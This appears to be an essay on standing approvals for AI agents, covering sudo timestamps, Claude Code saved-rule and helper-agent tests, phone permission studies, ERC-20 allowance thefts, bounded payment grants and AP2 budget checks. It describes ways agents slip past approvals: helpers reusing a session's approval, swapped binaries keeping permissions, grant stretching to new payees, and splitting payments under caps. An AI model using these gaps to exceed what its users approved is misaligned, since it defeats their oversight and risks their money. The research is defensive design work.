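The password confirms who is at the keyboard but doesn't show that the user approved any particular command. A user who enters it to install a font can delete the system's files two minutes later without being asked for it again, and so can a script running in the same terminal. This risk was tolerable when the person who typed the password also typed the commands. An agent that shares the terminal can also run commands without a password during the same five minutes, and the user may not read them.

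The command `sudo -k` ends sudo's grace period early. Older versions did this by setting the stored time to 1 January 1970, so a user who could set the computer's clock to that date could make the cancelled approval valid again. The maintainers fixed this in 2013. Where it can, sudo now measures the grace period with a clock that users can't turn back.

### Old rules and helper agents in Claude Code

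In a working draft of September 2026, Wang tested how Claude Code handles saved rules. Before each run, Wang edited the settings file to allow a command, as if a user had saved that rule in an earlier session, and then gave the agent a harmless task that needed the command. Claude Code ran the command without a new approval prompt in all 20 runs.

To test helper agents, Wang gave the main session permission to run one script, which added a line to a file. The prompt told the main agent to pass the job to a helper that had no permission of its own. The helper used the main session's approval in 18 of 19 runs. Claude Code records which agent makes a call, but according to Wang, it doesn't compare that record with the permission rule.

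With so few runs, the true rates could be as low as 84% and 75%. All the runs used one version of Claude Code with one model. Each run began with a summary of an earlier session, so the runs may have influenced one another. The "earlier session" in the first test was only a made-up identifier, because Claude Code's saved rules don't record which session the user created them in. Wang tried to repeat the work on Codex, but found no approval step to observe in the mode that lets a script control it.

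The larger dispute is whether the first result is a failure at all. It is one only under Wang's own rule that an approval belongs to one session and one agent. According to Anthropic's documentation, an approval can carry over to later sessions, so 20 out of 20 is the correct result by that standard. A user who clicks "don't ask again" would also be annoyed to get the same question the next day.

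The helper result is harder to dismiss, because a user can approve a command for the agent they are talking to without knowing that this agent may hand the work to another. The harm still depends on the helper. Most users probably wouldn't mind a helper that does the same job under the same instructions, but one that has just read a stranger's web page poses a different risk.

A saved rule can also permit more than its text suggests in the session where the user created it. In another of Wang's experiments, a rule allowed the agent to run a project's tests, and in all 20 runs the test program then read a file that the rule didn't mention. A rule for `cat`, which normally displays a file, still applied in all 20 runs after Wang replaced `cat` with a different program of the same name. But Claude Code did not extend one tool's permission to another tool. When Wang allowed its web-fetching tool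 to visit one site, the agent could not use that permission to reach another address with a shell command in any of 19 runs.

Wang's remedy, Approval Token, adds the session, the agent and an expiry to each approval and protects them with a message authentication code. Applied to the recorded runs, it would have blocked all 20 uses from the supposed earlier session and all 18 by helpers. It also blocked six new live runs, three of each kind. None of those agents finished its task, partly because the prompts or the agents themselves ruled out other ways of doing it. The token had no effect on the test program that read an extra file, because the command still matched the rule exactly.

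### Why a session limit is not a time limit

Wang argues that a token needs both a session and an expiry, because they protect against different things. Suppose the manager gives a standing approval at 9:00, valid for one hour. At 9:20 the manager closes the chat and opens a new one about a different supplier. The approval still has 40 minutes left, and only a session limit prevents its use in the new chat.

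If the approval has a session limit but no expiry, and the manager leaves the chat open, the agent can still pay on Friday because the session hasn't ended, even though the manager stopped watching it four days earlier.

Users may choose "for this session" because it sounds short, but a session lasts as long as the program keeps it open. A session can also be too short. If the agent pays the monthly invoice in a new session each time, an approval limited to one session won't cover the second invoice. An approval for this task has to last across sessions, which makes an end date even more important, and it should name the agent and the task that may use it.

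### Does one yes predict the next?

A standing approval is based on the assumption that the manager would approve each later action too. The best evidence on this comes from phones, which for years have shown users a permission prompt the first time an app requests access and then reused the answer.

Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (*Android Permissions Remystified*, 2015) gave 36 people phones that recorded every time an app used a permission over a week. When asked afterwards about a sample of these uses, participants said they would have blocked more than a third, and at least 80% of participants wanted to block at least one. Their answers depended partly on whether the app was on the screen at the time. For example, someone who lets a map app use their location while they look for a street may not want it to check again at night.

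Two years later, Wijesekera and colleagues followed 131 people for *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*. They built a program that detected changes in circumstances and asked the user again only when its prediction was uncertain. It predicted users' decisions correctly 96.8% of the time and made about a quarter as many errors as asking once and reusing the answer. This implies that the reused answer was wrong in roughly one decision out of seven or eight.

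In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Yuhao Wu and colleagues (2025) studied people's decisions about sharing personal data when using AI agents. People were fairly consistent within one kind of situation and less so across situations. A program predicted their decisions with 66.9% accuracy when it had no record of the person's earlier decisions. Adding one to four earlier decisions raised accuracy by 10.8 percentage points, and the best version reached 85.1%. High-confidence predictions were right 94.4% of the time, which suggests letting the program handle those cases and asking the person about the rest.

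None of these studies concerned payments, and a manager who pays the same supplier every month is probably more predictable than a phone user. But the required accuracy is also higher. By the same simple reasoning as for the validity window, let p be the chance that the manager would refuse the next payment, L the loss if it goes out anyway, and c the cost of asking. Not asking is cheaper while

pL < c

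If asking the manager costs $2 and a wrong payment loses $500, a standing approval is reasonable only if p is below 0.4%, or one payment in 250. If the manager would notice only 13.6% of bad invoices, the detection rate for dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, asking prevents fewer losses, so the limit rises to about 2.9%. An error rate of one in seven or eight would be far too high in both cases. But if most wrong payments cost the company only $20 to recover, a standing approval is reasonable as long as fewer than one in ten payments goes wrong.

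In the phone studies, people also changed their minds when the situation changed. This suggests that a standing approval should end early, and the agent should ask again, when something about the payment changes, such as a new bank account or a sharp rise in the amount.

### Token allowances on Ethereum

Permanent approvals have cost Ethereum users a lot of money. Most Ethereum tokens follow a standard called ERC-20, which lets a user give an allowance to a smart contract (a program on the blockchain). The user signs once, naming the contract and a maximum amount. The contract can then withdraw tokens up to that amount at any later time and send them to anyone, without a new signature.

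The standard has no field for an end date, so whatever the contract hasn't withdrawn stays available until the user changes the allowance. Many applications also request the largest allowance the system can store, so that users don't have to pay a network fee for another approval.

In *Penny Wise and Pound Foolish* (2022), Dabao Wang, Hang Feng and colleagues examined 25.4 million approvals on Ethereum up to July 2021. About 15.2 million (60%) were unlimited. All 22 applications they tested requested unlimited amounts, and only 5 of 31 applications and wallets let the user choose a smaller amount. Just 0.2% of users approved only what they needed and spent it promptly, which the researchers considered good practice.

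An allowance becomes dangerous when the approved contract turns out to have a flaw. In January 2022 Multichain, a service for moving tokens between blockchains, announced that anybody could use one of its contracts to withdraw certain tokens from people who had approved it. Thieves started doing so almost at once and took roughly $6 million, about half of which Multichain later recovered. A month after the warning, by Multichain's count, some 3,100 of nearly 8,000 affected addresses still had not revoked their approvals. Revoking worked for everyone who did it, but people first had to hear a warning about a service they might have tried once and forgotten.

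In July 2024, thieves took about $11.6 million from 153 wallets through LI.FI, a similar service. LI.FI had just added a faulty component to its contract, so the old approvals covered code that hadn't existed when the users signed. According to the company, only wallets with unlimited allowances lost money. A $500 allowance is used up once the user has spent $500, so thieves couldn't have used it to take more.

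Even lowering an allowance can let a contract withdraw more than the old limit. Suppose a contract may withdraw $500 and the user reduces this to $300. A dishonest operator who sees this coming can have the contract withdraw $500 just before the change takes effect and $300 just after, for a total of $800. The standard therefore advises setting the allowance to zero first, and the user should check that the contract hasn't used the old amount before setting the new one. An agent's standing approval has the same problem if the system treats each new limit as a fresh budget. The system should keep one running total of what the agent has spent and compare it with the current limit.

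Permit2, a contract from the exchange Uniswap, lets users sign a separate permission for each application, with an amount and an expiry date. The user first gives Permit2 itself one allowance, usually unlimited. The application permissions expire automatically, but the allowance to Permit2 remains.

### Bounded grants

For the monthly invoice, the manager could approve payments to this supplier's account of up to $550 each, no more than $2,200 in all, at most four times, until the end of April. This is a bounded grant, a standing approval with limits that software can check. If everything goes wrong, the supplier receives $2,200. Each limit deals with a different problem, and none is enough alone:

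| Limit | What it stops | What could still happen if it were the only limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed recipient | Payments to a stranger | Any number of payments, of any size, to the supplier |
| Cap per use | One very large payment | A hundred payments of $550 |
| Total cap | Losses above $2,200 | The whole $2,200 goes to a stranger |
| Number of uses | A fifth payment | Four payments of $50,000 |
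| Expiry | Use of a forgotten grant in May | Unlimited payments in April |
| One session | Use in an unrelated conversation | Unlimited payments in a session that stays open |

ASU, the gateway that Kodathala and colleagues built, creates such grants when the manager ticks "allow similar" while approving a payment. The gateway writes the grant, so the agent can't choose its terms, and the manager's phone signs the terms together with the payment. Only the amount, up to a cap, and text of limited length can vary, and only if the grant explicitly allows it. All other details, including recipients, accounts, file paths and web addresses, stay fixed. The grant also has a total cap, a maximum number of uses and an expiry, and works for only one tool in one session.

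A separate limit applies to everything the agent does for a user, apart from reading. By default, ASU requires a new approval after five actions or $200 within ten minutes, and an existing grant cannot replace that approval. This stops an agent from splitting a large payment into small ones. In the researchers' simulations, splitting always worked without the limit and never with it. A single $500 payment exceeds the default, so the company would have to raise the limit before a grant could cover the supplier.

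Kodathala and colleagues then tested "grant stretching", in which an agent tries to use an existing approval for a new recipient. When approvals weren't tied to particular actions, the attempt succeeded every time. They compared ASU with a version that showed the same details but didn't offer grants, using two simulated approvers. The attentive one read the main fields but missed a changed recipient 20% of the time. The careless one approved without reading 30% of the time.

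| Simulated approver | Attack success without a grant | Attack success with a grant |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Careless | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Without a grant, the payment to a stranger arrives as one more request, and the attentive approver occasionally misses that the recipient has changed. If the approver has already approved a grant to the right supplier, the gateway catches the change by comparing the recipients. The careless approver does worse with grants, because approving one without reading it can authorize every later payment to the wrong recipient.

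Each rate comes from 20 trials, so the first difference amounts to four trials and the second to eight. The researchers also chose the approvers' error rates, and real managers may be careless one day and attentive the next. The direction of the results is more useful than their size, and it suggests that creating a grant should take more effort than approving a single payment, perhaps with a separate screen that lists the limits and the most the company could lose.

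The simulations by Kodathala and colleagues didn't establish that grants reduce fatigue. The simulated approvers became less careful with every prompt, but grants made no difference because none of the tasks repeated a similar action. When the system asked about every action, 35% of attacks succeeded, compared with 62% when it asked about none and 31% when it asked only about amounts and new payees. Most of the successful attacks under that last policy came from actions it allowed without a question. The order of the three policies changed with the assumed level of fatigue.

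Their Tamarin proof shows that a payment under a grant always has the tool and recipient that the manager approved, and never exceeds the approved amount. This result depends on assumptions about the manager, the approval page and the phone. The proof also shows, without those assumptions, that a grant cannot be used more than the maximum number of times. It does not cover the expiry or any text that the grant leaves open. For example, an instruction to the supplier in a payment's memo field could do harm that no cap on the amount would prevent.

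### Budgets and past spending

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google published in 2025, lets a person sign a mandate before an agent shops for them. An open mandate sets conditions, such as permitted payees, currency and budget, for purchases the agent makes while the person is away. Kodathala and colleagues tried to get around these conditions in version 0.2.0 of Google's sample software, but it enforced the fixed ones. It rejected a different payee or currency, and it matched payees by identifier, so a misleading name didn't get aiffererent payee accepted.

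The budget was different. Suppose the manager signs a mandate for $1,000, and the agent has already spent S dollars under it. A new payment of a dollars is within the budget only if

S + a ≤ 1,000

The signed mandate contains the $1,000 limit, and the payment request contains the amount of the new payment. Neither contains the total already spent, because the manager signed the mandate before the agent had spent anything, and it can't be updated after signing. In AP2, the program that requests the check has to supply the record of past spending. If the company's developer hasn't stored that record, the check treats every payment as the first, so repeated payments of $600 would all pass, even though two already exceed the limit.

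Kodathala and colleagues attribute this to the developer who builds on AP2 and don't consider it a break of the signed mandate. But a developer who sees "budget: $1,000" in a signed document may reasonably assume that the software enforces it, and the person who signed is even less likely to find out whether it does.

Adding up isn't enough if two workers do it at the same time. With $500 already spent, both could read that figure, add their own $500, find that the total is exactly $1,000, and pay. The enforcement point has to check the limits and record the spending in one step, as it does when it uses up an approval for a single payment:

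```sql
UPDATE grants
SET spent = spent + 500, uses = uses + 1
WHERE id = 'G7'
  AND status = 'active'
  AND spent + 500 <= total_cap
  AND uses < max_uses
  AND expires_at > CURRENT_TIMESTAMP;
```

If the command changes no entry, the manager gets a new request. A payment with an unknown result must keep counting against the budget until the bank confirms that it failed. Otherwise, the agent could spend the same $500 twice.

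The total also has to include spending everywhere the agent can use the approval. If the agent presents one $1,000 mandate to two shops, and each adds up only its own sales, the agent can spend $2,000. The shops therefore need a shared record, just as two payment sites do for a single-use approval.

Even when the total is correct, the agent can pay the same invoice twice within the budget. Suppose the agent has paid the January, February and March invoices under the grant, but the reply to March's payment gets lost and the agent pays that invoice again. The second $500 payment passes every check because it goes to the right account, stays within both caps and is the fourth of four permitted uses. The company may not notice this until the grant has no uses left for April's invoice. The grant therefore also needs to limit the agent to one payment per invoice number, and the enforcement point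 has to store the invoice number with each use.
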